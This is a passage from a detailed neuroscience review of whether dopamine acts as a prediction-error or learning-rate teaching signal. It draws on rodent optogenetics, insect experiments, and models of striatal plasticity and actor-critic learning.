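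Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a rival theory, in which dopamine neurons signal whether a meaningful event has a cause in the recent past. He told Mesa that the finding does not completely rule this out, because his model also involves comparing the value of the current state with that of the previous one.

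## Does dopamine teach? Tests in rodents and insects

A teaching signal changes an animal's later behaviour by changing what the animal has learned. To test whether dopamine does this, experimenters add or remove dopamine activity at a chosen moment and watch what the animal does afterwards.

Stimulating dopamine neurons can change an animal's behaviour even if dopamine is not a teaching signal. The stimulation might act as a reward, which the animal seeks as it would sugar. Bech and colleagues describe mice that spent more time wherever light activated their dopamine neurons, and mice that kept pressing a lever for this stimulation even when it came with a shock to the feet. Dopamine might also have an immediate effect, making an animal lick or approach more vigorously in the next second without having learned anything. Testing the animal on a later day, with the laser off, rules out an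 immediate effect. Reward is harder to rule out, because an unexpected extra reward produces a prediction error of its own.

### Adding and removing errors

If dopamine is the error that is missing in blocking, supplying it artificially should make a rat learn about the redundant cue.

In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) trained rats to enter a port for sucrose during a 30-second sound. After 14 or 15 sessions, they added a flashing lamp to the sound for four days and kept the sucrose the same. In one group, they used laser light to activate VTA dopamine neurons on one side of the brain each time the sucrose arrived, for one second at 20 pulses per second. One control group received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein that lets it activate the neurons. Another received the stimulation between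 trials instead.

The next day, the researchers switched on the lamp alone, without sucrose or stimulation. On the first presentation, the rats that had received stimulation with their sucrose spent more time in the port than either control group. Averaged over all three presentations, the difference among the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The best-known evidence that dopamine can drive learning therefore comes largely from the first trial in each of 28 rats.

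A second experiment tested whether dopamine could prevent unlearning. The researchers replaced the sucrose with water and activated the dopamine neurons for three seconds at each delivery. Control rats soon lost interest in the sound, while stimulated rats kept going to the port. A day later, without stimulation, the stimulated rats still reached the port faster but no longer spent more time there, so part of the original effect was probably immediate rather than learned. When the researchers withheld the liquid, both differences lasted until the next day, which is better evidence of learning. The stimulated rats still responded less than they had originally, perhaps because the stimulation did not fully cancel the natural dip in dopamine.

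Monkeys show a similar effect. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, monkeys learned within 20 to 25 repetitions to prefer a picture followed by juice and optogenetic stimulation over one followed by juice alone. Their dopamine neurons also came to respond more strongly to that picture.

A burst of dopamine firing might help an animal learn simply by drawing its attention to whatever is happening, since new and striking events also excite dopamine neurons. But if a pause in firing weakened what an animal had learned, attention would not explain it. Chang, Esber and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*, using a modified form of a procedure called over-expectation. In the usual form, a rat learns that each of two cues predicts a reward,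 then gets only one reward when both cues appear together. Because it got less than it expected, it later responds less to each cue. Chang and colleagues found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons at the time of reward had the same effect as a real shortfall. Later work found that brief pauses could turn a cue into a signal that no reward was coming, but prolonged ones could not.

### The burst at the cue

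These experiments changed dopamine at the time of reward, when TD learning and the Rescorla-Wagner rule make the same predictions. In TD learning, the burst at a cue is also an error, which should teach the animal about whatever came before the cue. But the burst might instead signal the prediction itself, meaning how much reward the animal expects after the cue.

Researchers separated these possibilities in 16 rats that had learned that a visual cue predicted food. They then played one of two new sounds before the visual cue and gave no food, so that the rats could learn about the sounds by second-order conditioning. With one sound, they used a laser to silence VTA dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before the visual cue. With the other, they silenced the neurons at a random moment between trials. In a later test with the laser off, the rats responded less to the first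 sound than to the second. This fits TD learning, in which the sound gains no value without the error on moving from the sound to the visual cue, γV(visual cue) − V(sound).

Silencing the burst would have given the same result, however, if it had erased the prediction of food, because the error depends on that prediction. The researchers therefore used the same rats in a blocking experiment, in which the visual cue appeared together with a new sound and food followed. If the prediction depended on the burst, silencing the burst should have made the food surprising again, and the rats should have learned about the sound. They responded to it no more than to a sound blocked in the ordinary way, and they responded less to both sounds than to a control sound, so the prediction evidently survived without the burst.

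The blocking half of the argument depends on finding no difference between two sounds, and a small experiment can miss a real difference by chance. The second-order effect was also modest. However, silencing changed the rats' responding only in the later test, not during training, as one would expect if dopamine affected what they learned.

### Error or extra reward

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether stimulation simply made the sucrose better by pairing the stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours of sucrose. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour. But rats in the same experiments would also poke their noses into a hole to obtain the stimulation, so it may still have acted as a separate reward.

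Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, reasoned that a rat can learn to expect any reward that always comes with its food, even an artificial one, but not an error, because an error is whatever the rat failed to expect. They first reproduced the unblocking effect in 15 rats. Then, with 36 rats, they gave one group stimulation with the food from the start of training on cue A, and continued it when they added a new cue, X.

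Suppose the food is worth 1 and the stimulation adds a reward worth 0.5. By the end of the first phase, A predicts 1.5. The food and stimulation together are worth 1.5, so there is no error and X gains nothing. If the stimulation instead supplies an error regardless of what the rat predicts, X should gain strength. In the test, these rats spent about as much time at the food port during X as during a control cue that had been free to gain strength. Blocking was normal in rats without the light-sensitive protein, rats stimulated between trials, and rats stimulated with the food only on control trials. Stimulation on control trials did not increase responding to the control cue, which is further evidence that it did not make the food more valuable.

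This argument depends on how the laser combines with the rat's own error. If it simply adds 0.5, A's value will rise to 1.5, and the rat's own error of −0.5 will then cancel the addition. X will gain nothing, just as if the stimulation were a reward. The two accounts make different predictions only if the laser sets the dopamine signal regardless of the rat's prediction. That is plausible, because light can force a neuron to fire when its inputs would otherwise silence it, and the firing rate of dopamine neurons cannot fall far below its usual level. But the behaviour alone cannot confirm that the laser works this way.

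Usypchuk and colleagues considered the issue settled, although they allowed that stimulation may act as a reward when an animal has to work for it. In *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary on a newer study of the same question, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) also conclude that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error and not simply by raising the reward's perceived value.

Work on choice suggests why animals might pursue the stimulation anyway. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* describes an experiment in which mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction produced a sound 70 per cent of the time and the other only 10 per cent, and the better direction switched without warning. After the sound, a mouse could lick a spout to receive a one-second burst of VTA stimulation. The mice adjusted their choices by trial and error, but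 further tests indicated that they were working for the sound and not for the stimulation itself. Dopamine had given the sound value, so it acted as a reward.

Dopamine stimulation does not always give cues value of their own. In three rat experiments reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, cues paired with stimulation instead became linked to the events that followed. This result still supports a teaching role for dopamine, but it challenges the simplest version of TD learning.

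### Setting the rate of learning

Coddington and colleagues agree that dopamine affects learning but dispute that it is the error. In their view, a mouse can learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, directly from how well it performed, without first learning the value of each state. Their model changes the policy according to:

change in policy ∝ β × performance error

The performance error compares the time the mouse took to collect its reward with the expected time. Dopamine corresponds to the learning rate β, which sets the size of the correction, whereas in TD learning it corresponds to the error δ, which sets both the size and the direction.

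The difference matters most when a correction is negative. Suppose the mouse's performance would normally reduce its licking by 0.1. If dopamine is the learning rate, doubling it makes the reduction 0.2. If dopamine is the error, extra dopamine makes the reduction smaller and may turn it into an increase.

To develop the model, the researchers followed nine thirsty mice from their first day of training. A half-second tone came a second before a drop of sweetened water, which arrived whatever the mouse did. Over about 800 trials, the mice became faster at collecting the water. They prepared for it by licking and moving during the wait, and they reacted faster when it arrived. Preparation and reaction improved at different speeds, and together they explained about 69 per cent of the variation in collection time. A simple policy-learning model fitted the mice's behaviour better than a value-learning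 model with the same number of adjustable parameters. In a more detailed simulation, learners ended up collecting water faster when their dopamine-like signal set the learning rate than when it carried the error.

Dopamine responses in the accumbens also fit TD learning poorly. The response to the tone grew steadily over the 800 trials, but the response to the water did not fall significantly. Mice with different initial dopamine responses to water later learned to behave differently, but those initial responses did not predict how strongly dopamine later responded to the tone.

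The most direct test is the team's calibrated stimulation. Mice ended up licking less when the stimulation came on trials with anticipatory licking than when it came on trials without it. The learning-rate model predicted this result, but a reward for licking, or a positive error at that moment, should have had the opposite effect. Much stronger stimulation did have the opposite effect, so the strength of the light matters in other experiments too. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of their stimulation on dopamine release in awake animals still had to be measured.

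The learning-rate account does not easily explain the silencing results. A learning rate of zero should stop learning, but Chang and colleagues found that a pause in dopamine firing caused rats to unlearn. They did not calibrate the pause to a natural dip, as Coddington and colleagues did for their bursts, so a comparison using calibrated pauses would be useful.

More recent experiments conflict on whether dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflects the learning rate or prediction errors. In 2026, researchers let untrained mice roam an arena about two metres wide with six places to find water, each with its own reward schedule. Within the first session, the mice divided their visits in proportion to the rewards they had collected. A model with a single, changing learning rate for all six options reproduced their choices. Dopamine in the core of the accumbens followed that rate more closely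 than it followed prediction errors at individual options, and altering dopamine changed learning as the model predicted. However, in rats whose learning rate rose and fell with their beliefs about hidden changes in reward, accumbens dopamine reflected prediction errors that did not depend on the learning rate.

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* describes mice that learned to turn a wheel to bring a picture to the centre of a screen, and follows them from the first day to expert performance. Early on, dopamine in the outer dorsal striatum rose mainly when the mouse succeeded and received water. Its later pattern reflected how each mouse had learned, and wheel movements contributed almost nothing to it. These differences between mice fit an account in which dopamine teaches, though researchers disagree about what kind of teaching signal it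 is.

The size of natural rewards has received less attention, because experimenters usually give tiny drops so that animals will complete many trials. In 2026, researchers gave untrained mice unusually large rewards in five tasks. The mice could learn much more efficiently, with separate benefits within sessions, between sessions and in their engagement with the task. Larger rewards produced larger and longer dopamine release in the ventral striatum. Using light to prolong the dopamine response to a reward reproduced much, but not all, of the benefit.

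Either account can explain faster learning, since a larger reward creates a larger error and a higher learning rate would enlarge the correction. The effect on engagement is harder to explain with a pure error signal, because it depended on the absolute size of the reward, not on how far it exceeded expectations.

### Effects on the same trial

In these theories, dopamine influences behaviour only through learning, whether it represents the error or the learning rate. The review *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) describes a broader view as prevalent, in which striatal dopamine also affects how an animal performs what it has already learned.

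Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, looked for such an effect in recordings from five earlier studies of mice that smelled an odour and then received water. Even in fully trained mice, stronger dopamine responses to the odour came with more anticipatory licking on the same trial. In one data set, the correlation averaged 0.33 across 14 mice on the last day of training. The mice also started licking slightly sooner on trials with stronger dopamine responses.

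Such a correlation need not mean that dopamine caused the licking. Smelling the odour more clearly on some trials could increase both a mouse's expectation of reward and its dopamine response. In the researchers' simulations, this kind of noise produced a similar but weaker correlation even when licking depended only on value. They therefore examined spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials, when there was no odour. Licking increased in the quarter of a second after a peak, and larger peaks preceded larger increases. The pattern disappeared in mice that were also receiving extra rewards announced by a second odour, so something else seems to control when dopamine has this effect. Changes in arousal could also raise dopamine and licking together.

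Silencing provides better evidence. In an earlier experiment, researchers silenced dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of trials, and mice licked less on those trials. Hennig and colleagues simulated this experiment in two kinds of TD learner. Silencing reduced licking on the silenced trials when licking depended on the prediction error at the cue, but not when it depended only on the learned value. They knew of only one experiment with random silencing in this type of task, so the argument depends heavily on its result.

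The finding is compatible with TD learning, because the same error could adjust predictions for the future and make the animal respond more vigorously now. But the finding makes it hard to interpret experiments that measure behaviour only during stimulation, including the first day of the sucrose-to-water test by Steinberg and colleagues.

In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured subtle movements in head-fixed mice with force sensors while recording and manipulating VTA dopamine neurons. They argue that performance explains the activity that others attribute to learning. The next-day tests are the main evidence against a purely performance-based account, because an effect on movement should end when the stimulation does.

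### Insects

Insects have simpler nervous systems, and researchers can find the same neuron in different individuals. A honeybee extends its proboscis, or tongue, when sugar water touches its antennae, and after a few pairings of an odour with sugar, it does so in response to the odour alone. In 1993 Martin Hammer replaced the sugar with the activity of a single neuron, VUMmx1, which fires strongly when a bee tastes sugar. He injected current to make the neuron fire just after the bee smelled an odour, and the bee later extended its proboscis to that odour. When he injected the current before presenting the odour, the bee did not learn.

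VUMmx1 releases octopamine, a chemical relative of noradrenaline, rather than dopamine, but its responses change with training much as those of monkey dopamine neurons do. After training, the neuron responds to an odour that predicts sugar and responds less to sugar that follows that odour. Hammer's experiment shows that a brief signal from one cell can replace a reward in learning, but not that the bee's brain computes a TD error.

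Blocking can suggest that an animal computes errors, but it could also arise because two cues compete for the animal's limited attention or for a limited amount of learning. Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, addressed this problem in crickets with an effect they call auto-blocking. In earlier work, they had paired an odour with a water reward while a drug blocked octopamine signalling. The crickets showed no sign of learning, and later pairings without the drug also failed to teach them. The researchers propose that the crickets had learned to predict the water under the drug without learning to respond to the odour, so the later pairings produced no error. Competition between cues cannot explain this, because there was only one cue. They found blocking and auto-blocking again when they paired odours with salt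 water, which crickets avoid, and linked the error in this aversive learning to dopamine neurons.

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has given the most detailed picture of where teaching signals act. Flies learn about odours in the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures that each contain about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Any one odour activates only a small fraction of these cells. In each mushroom body, the Kenyon cells' long axons run through 15 compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons and its own output neurons. Some output neurons promote approach and others promote avoidance.

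When dopamine arrives in a compartment just after an odour, it weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to that compartment's output neurons. If a fly smells an odour and then receives a shock, the shock activates dopamine neurons in compartments whose output neurons promote approach. The odour then drives those outputs less, and the fly tends to avoid it. Sugar activates other dopamine neurons, many of them in compartments whose outputs promote avoidance, so the fly tends to approach the odour. Researchers can replace either the shock or the sugar by activating the appropriate dopamine neurons directly. Flies therefore use dopamine to learn about both good and bad outcomes, and what they learn depends on which compartments receive it, so a single error signal broadcast throughout the brain would be a poor description of this system.

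Whether flies compute prediction errors is less certain. Several attempts to demonstrate blocking in flies have failed, as expected if each pairing weakens synapses regardless of what the fly already predicts. Other evidence suggests that flies do compute them. When an odour that used to predict a shock comes without one, reward-related dopamine neurons help the fly unlearn its fear. Flies also show second-order conditioning, and when they choose between odours with different chances of reward, learning rules that include expected reward fit their choices better than rules that ignore it. The anatomy would allow such a computation, because some output neurons connect back to dopamine neurons, so what a fly has learned could change its next teaching signal.

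Experiments on flies also bear on the dispute about dopamine's immediate effects. In 2021 Vanessa Ruta's laboratory at Rockefeller University recorded mushroom-body dopamine neurons while flies tracked an odour. These neurons respond to rewards and punishments, but their activity also followed the fly's movements, especially those that mattered most for tracking the odour at that moment. Altering dopamine signalling during the pursuit changed how strongly the flies tracked the odour. The same set of neurons can thus teach a fly about an odour and immediately affect how it steers towards that odour.

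## How dopamine changes synapses and shapes the choice of actions

In the fly's mushroom body, dopamine changes only the synapses that an odour has just activated. In the mammalian striatum, dopamine must also change the right synapses, but on a much larger scale. When a thirsty mouse licks a spout and water arrives a second later, dopamine neurons fire. By then the neurons that started the lick may have gone quiet, and the dopamine reaches thousands of synapses that had nothing to do with the lick. Bech and colleagues call picking out the right synapses the credit assignment problem. It is hard because reward always comes after the action, and the animal keeps moving, seeing and hearing in the meantime.

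### Three factors and a fading trace

In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. This rule ignores whether the activity led to anything good. A three-factor rule adds a signal such as dopamine, as Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, set out in two equations:

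de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e M(t)

Here x is the activity of the input neuron, y is the state of the receiving neuron, f and g are functions of them, and η is a learning rate. The eligibility trace e rises when both neurons are active and then fades with time constant τ. The synaptic strength w changes only if the third factor M arrives before the trace has gone. M is positive when dopamine rises above its usual level and negative when it falls below.

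Suppose the lick raises e to 1 at one synapse and τ is one second. When the water comes a second later, e has fallen to 0.37. A brief burst of dopamine with a total M of 0.5 then strengthens the synapse by 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.18, and a dip of the same size would weaken it by the same amount. At a neighbouring synapse whose input was silent, e is 0, so the same dopamine has no effect. If the burst came four seconds after the lick, it would strengthen the first synapse by only 0.009.

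The trace has to last about as long as the time from an action to its result. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grasps at a bottle three times and succeeds on the third attempt. If the attempts come three, two and one seconds before the milk, the trace left from each when the milk arrives depends on τ as follows.

| Time constant τ | First attempt (failed) | Second attempt (failed) | Third attempt (succeeded) |
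|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 second | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10 seconds | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The baby learns nothing with the shortest trace, while with the longest, the failed movements gain nearly as much as the successful one. Theorists therefore expected the trace to last roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds, well before anyone had good measurements.

### Measuring the window

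In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Sho Yagishita and colleagues measured how the timing of dopamine release affects the growth of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory input. A spine grows as its synapse strengthens. Using brain slices, they watched single spines on D1 neurons in the core of the nucleus accumbens. They used a laser to release glutamate at one spine, then made the neuron fire three spikes, and repeated this pairing ten times in a second. They also used light to make dopamine axons release a burst lasting a third of a second. They ran the sequence 15 times and varied the delay of the burst between experiments.

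Pairing without dopamine left the spine unchanged. The spine grew only if a dopamine burst began between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the start of the pairing, and it grew most at 0.6 seconds. A burst one second before the pairing, or five seconds after its start, had no effect. The enlarged spines also carried larger currents, so the synapses had become stronger. Some reviews count the delay from the end of the pairing instead, so the delays they report are a second shorter.

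Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, modelled the chemistry behind the window. Pairing lets calcium into the spine, and dopamine acting on D1 receptors releases a signalling protein inside the cell. An enzyme called adenylyl cyclase 1 needs both signals at once to start a chain of reactions that protects CaMKII, an enzyme that enlarges the spine, from being switched off. In the model, the cyclase starts responding to calcium after about 0.3 seconds and stays responsive for about two more seconds, which reproduces the experimental window. The researchers chose both delays themselves, and nobody knows what causes the first. But a drug that blocks the cyclase did stop the chain of reactions in real spines.

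Many rewards take longer than two seconds to arrive. TD learning offers a way around this limit, because after training the dopamine burst comes at the earliest reliable sign of reward. If a rat presses a lever and a feeder clicks, the burst at the click can fall inside the two-second window even if the rat takes ten seconds to reach the food. The length of the window may also differ between brain regions. Gerstner and colleagues describe experiments in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in which dopamine supplied a minute after the pairing still changed the result from a weaker synapse to a stronger one.

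Dopamine also rises and falls with things other than reward, so a synapse that responded to every burst would change even when the burst did not signal reward. Timing may not be the only safeguard against this. Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues (2022), in *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons*, found that striatal synapses change when dopamine and activity in the receiving neuron coincide with a pause in the neurons that release acetylcholine. That pause would be a fourth factor, marking which bursts lead to learning.

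### Opposite rules in D1 and D2 neurons

In D2 neurons the effect of dopamine is reversed: inputs strengthen when dopamine falls after the two neurons have been active together. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, write the two rules with the same three factors:

Δw(D1) = f₁(δ) · y · x

Δw(D2) = f₂(δ) · y · x

Here δ is dopamine relative to its usual level, f₁ increases with δ, and f₂ decreases with it. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence for these opposite effects from measurements of spine size, enzyme activity inside the cells, and synapses under controlled spike timing.

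A possible reason is that, according to Bech and colleagues, D2 receptors bind dopamine about a hundred times more tightly than D1 receptors. At the background dopamine level, D2 receptors are probably nearly full and D1 receptors nearly empty. A burst therefore mainly affects D1 receptors, and a dip mainly affects D2 receptors.

Haruo Kasai's laboratory, which did the 2014 slice experiment, tested the effect of dopamine dips in work that Bech and colleagues review. Mice that had learned that one tone predicted a reward at first licked in response to other tones too. They stopped after hearing those tones repeatedly without reward, and dopamine in the accumbens dipped on the unrewarded trials. In slices, a dip as short as 0.4 seconds allowed paired activity to enlarge the spines of D2 neurons, provided that the messenger adenosine was also acting on the cell. Blocking this kind of plasticity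 stopped mice from learning to tell the tones apart. But when the original tone stopped predicting reward, the mice unlearned the association without dips or D2 neurons, so the D2 rule explains how a mouse narrows down what it has learned but not every case in which it stops responding.

It is also uncertain whether a burst weakens the inputs to D2 neurons, as it would if their rule were the exact opposite of the rule for D1 neurons. Bech and colleagues report that rises in dopamine do not seem to reduce the activity of the relevant enzyme in D2 neurons. *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles* (2025) compares candidate rules for these synapses and does not choose one for every purpose.

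### From cortex to movement

Changes at these synapses affect behaviour through the direct and indirect pathways. Both pathways end at the output nuclei of the basal ganglia, the internal globus pallidus and the substantia nigra pars reticulata. Neurons in these nuclei fire steadily and inhibit the thalamus and the movement centres of the brainstem.

In the direct pathway, the cortex excites D1 neurons, which inhibit the output nuclei, so the thalamus and brainstem can start a movement. In the indirect pathway, the cortex excites D2 neurons, which inhibit the external globus pallidus. The external globus pallidus then inhibits the subthalamic nucleus less, so the subthalamic nucleus excites the output nuclei more, and they inhibit the thalamus more strongly. In the classical model, D1 neurons therefore promote movement ("go") and D2 neurons suppress it ("no-go"), and excess "no-go" activity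 causes the slowness of Parkinson's disease. A third, "hyperdirect" pathway runs from the cortex straight to the subthalamic nucleus, bypassing the striatum.

Bech and colleagues studied learning in the direct pathway by training thirsty mice to lick a spout within a second of a tiny deflection of one whisker. Both D1 and D2 neurons in the outer dorsal striatum responded more strongly to the deflection in trained mice than in untrained mice, but a very fast response, 20 to 50 milliseconds after the deflection, appeared to grow only in D1 neurons. Trained mice also licked when the researchers activated D1 neurons with light instead of moving the whisker, but not when they activated D2 neurons. This is what one would expect if reward had strengthened the path from whisker to D1 neuron to tongue, although the recordings compared different mice and did not follow single synapses.

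### Actor and critic

A state's value indicates how good the animal's prospects are, but not what it should do. In an actor-critic model, the critic learns values and the actor learns how strongly to prefer each action, and a single error δ trains both:

Critic: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Actor: H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α′δ

H(s, a) is the preference for action a in state s, and α and α′ are learning rates. Only the preference for the action just taken changes. The actor then turns preferences into probabilities:

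P(a) = exp(βH(s, a)) / Σ exp(βH(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and a larger β makes the learner choose its preferred action more consistently.

Suppose a mouse can press a left or a right lever, each trial ends with the press, both learning rates are 0.5 and β is 1. The critic's value and both preferences start at 0, so the mouse presses left half the time. It presses left and receives a reward of 1. The error is 1, the critic's value and the preference for left both rise to 0.5, and the chance of pressing left becomes 62 per cent. A second rewarded press on the left produces an error of only 0.5 and raises the chance to 68 per cent. Now the mouse presses right and gets nothing. Because the critic's value is 0.75, the error is −0.75, the preference for right falls to −0.375, and the chance of pressing left rises to 75 per cent. Without the critic, the error would have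 been 0 and the mouse would have learned nothing from the missing reward.

John O'Doherty and colleagues proposed in 2004 that the ventral striatum is the critic and the dorsal striatum the actor. This fits the anatomy, since dopamine neurons supply both regions. Damage to the striatum also has the effects expected from losing an actor. *Refinement of efficient encodings of movement in the dorsolateral striatum throughout learning* (2025) cites experiments in which animals with striatal lesions could not learn new motor skills and performed old ones badly, while motor cortex lesions disrupted a skill only if they were made before training. *Synaptic mechanisms modulate the spatiotemporal dynamics of striatal direct pathway neurons* (2026) notes that learning a motor skill or sequence strengthens the synapses from motor cortex to the outer dorsal striatum.

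The division may be less clear than the diagram shows. D1 neurons in the accumbens behave like a critic when they drive dopamine neurons, but in those experiments D1 neurons in the dorsal striatum affected dopamine in the same way.

### Two opposed actors

A single actor leaves out the split between D1 and D2 neurons. Collins and Frank, in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, replaced it with two. The G ("go") actor stands for D1 neurons and the N ("no-go") actor for D2 neurons. For the action just taken:

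G ← G + α_G · G · δ

N ← N − α_N · N · δ

Positive errors raise G and lower N, and negative errors do the opposite. The learner favours the action with the highest value of β_G·G − β_N·N. More dopamine at the moment of choice raises the weight β_G and lowers the weight β_N.

The extra G and N on the right-hand side, which stand for the activity of the receiving neuron, keep the two actors from carrying the same information. Without them, errors would simply add to G and subtract from N, and one actor would be redundant. With learning rates of 0.2 and both actors starting at 1, ten errors of +0.5 in a row raise G by 1.59, to 2.59, but lower N by only 0.65, to 0.35. G therefore distinguishes among good actions and N among bad ones.

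Dopamine at the time of choice can then change which differences between actions matter. Suppose one good action has G = 2.0 and N = 0.4, and another has G = 1.6 and N = 0.5. With both weights at 1, they score 1.6 and 1.1, a gap of 0.5. Raising β_G to 1.5 and lowering β_N to 0.5 widens the gap to 0.65, and the reverse setting narrows it to 0.35. If the G and N values are swapped, making both actions bad, the first setting narrows the gap and the second widens it. A learner with high dopamine is therefore better at choosing among good options, and one with low dopamine is better at avoiding the worst. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* extends the model with a critic that learns the values of actions.

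Parkinson's disease provides a test in people, because it destroys dopamine neurons and the usual medication raises dopamine. *By Carrot or by Stick* (Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, 2004) compared 30 patients, on or off medication, with 19 healthy older people matched for age, education and estimated verbal IQ. In one task, participants saw pairs of symbols and learned by trial and error which was more often correct. In the easiest pair, one symbol was correct 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The researchers then mixed the symbols into new pairs, on which a participant could do well by choosing the 80 per cent symbol, avoiding the 20 per cent symbol, or both.

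Parkinson's patients off medication were better at avoiding the bad symbol than at choosing the good one, and patients on medication showed the reverse. Frank and colleagues had predicted this from an earlier model of the two pathways. In that model, low dopamine weakens the bursts, so the D2 pathway dominates learning. Medication fills in the dips in dopamine, so patients learn less from bad outcomes. The opponent-actor model grew out of the same work a decade later, so it had to explain this result rather than predict it. Patients also learned and chose in the same medication state, so the result cannot show whether dopamine changed what they learned or how they used it, and the model allows for both.

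Stimulating the pathways separately avoids the complications of a disease. *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia* (Graybiel, 2025) describes work by Anatol Kreitzer's group in which mice sought out activation of their D1 neurons and avoided activation of their D2 neurons, which matches the signs of G and N. But in work by Ilana Witten's group, which Graybiel also cites, learning and decision-making changed the two pathways' effects and sometimes reversed them. Aryn Gittis's group inhibited the external globus pallidus directly, as D2 neurons do, and found that this did not slow mice down, although the mice briefly avoided the place where it happened. The group argues that D2 neurons slow movement mainly by inhibiting neighbouring D1 neurons, not through the long route that gives the indirect pathway its name.

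### Both pathways at once

In 2013 Cui and colleagues reported that in mice both D1 and D2 neurons become active as a movement begins, and many later recordings show the same pattern. This conflicts with the idea that D1 neurons start movements and D2 neurons prevent them, which predicts that D2 neurons should be quiet when an animal begins to move.

One reply to this objection predates it. In the 1990s, Jonathan Mink proposed that the direct pathway promotes the intended movement while the indirect pathway suppresses competing movements, so both should be active together. *Erasing “bad memories”*, a 2025 review, adds that direct manipulation still shows D2 neurons inhibiting movement, regardless of their activity in recordings.

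Lindsey and colleagues found that Mink's arrangement does not work with the D2 learning rule. Suppose a mouse turns left and receives a puff of air. D1 neurons for "left" were active, and so were the D2 neurons that suppress "right". Dopamine dips, which strengthens the inputs to the active D2 neurons. Next time, they suppress "right" more strongly, and the mouse is more likely to repeat its mistake. In simulations, learners with this arrangement learned a choice task when rewarded for correct choices, but failed when only punished for wrong ones. Earlier opponent-actor models avoid the problem by assuming that learning changes only the synapses for the chosen action, but they include no mechanism for this restriction in the brain.

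Their solution is an efference copy, a duplicate of the motor command sent back to the striatum once the action has been chosen. It excites both the D1 neurons that promote that action and the D2 neurons that suppress it. Let D and I be the activity of these two groups. The choice depends on the difference, D − I. In the simplest version of the model, where activity and plasticity are both linear, learning changes that difference in proportion to the sum:

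Δ(D − I) ∝ δ(D + I)

Suppose the response of the D1 neurons, D, is 0.6 and that of the D2 neurons, I, is 0.4, which favours the action by 0.2. The efference copy adds 1 to each, so the difference stays at 0.2 and the action is unaffected, but the sum rises from 1 to 3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of −1, D for the same input falls to 0.44 and I rises to 0.54. The difference is now −0.10, so the mouse tends to avoid the action. In this account, learning from mistakes requires activity in both pathways, which had looked like evidence against their opposition.

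Lindsey and colleagues checked this against earlier recordings of freely moving mice, whose behavior a computer had divided into short, repeated units of movement. Just before a given unit began, the D1 neurons associated with it were more active than usual and the corresponding D2 neurons were less active. Once it began, activity rose in both groups. The pattern also held in the four mice with simultaneous recordings of both groups. The recordings involved no explicit rewards, so they support the pattern of activity the model requires but don't show that mice learn from it.

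The same model addresses actions that the striatum did not choose. The motor cortex and cerebellum also drive behaviour, and in the ordinary actor-critic scheme the critic learns the value of whatever the whole brain happens to do. In simulations where another pathway guided most choices towards the correct one, a striatum trained on the ordinary TD error failed to learn them. It succeeded with the error from Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value Q for each action in each state:

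δ = r + max Q(next state, b) − Q(state, a)

Here a is the action just taken, and the maximum is over the actions b available next. This error fit dopamine recorded in the outer dorsal striatum of freely moving mice better than the TD error did. If this result holds up, dopamine in the actor's region depends on what the animal just did as well as on how good its situation was.

Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute describes a study, with Rui Costa as senior author, in which a computer tracked mice through wireless sensors and triggered dopamine release within moments of selected movements. The mice rapidly changed their whole pattern of behaviour, not just the movement that triggered the dopamine. A trace lasting a second or two would contribute to this, since it also marks whatever else the animal did just before the burst. Learning in the direct pathway also extends beyond food and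 water. Stanley, Choi and colleagues found that safety learning strengthened inputs to D1 neurons in the tail of the striatum (*Safety learning induces postsynaptic potentiation of direct pathway spiny projection neurons*, 2025).

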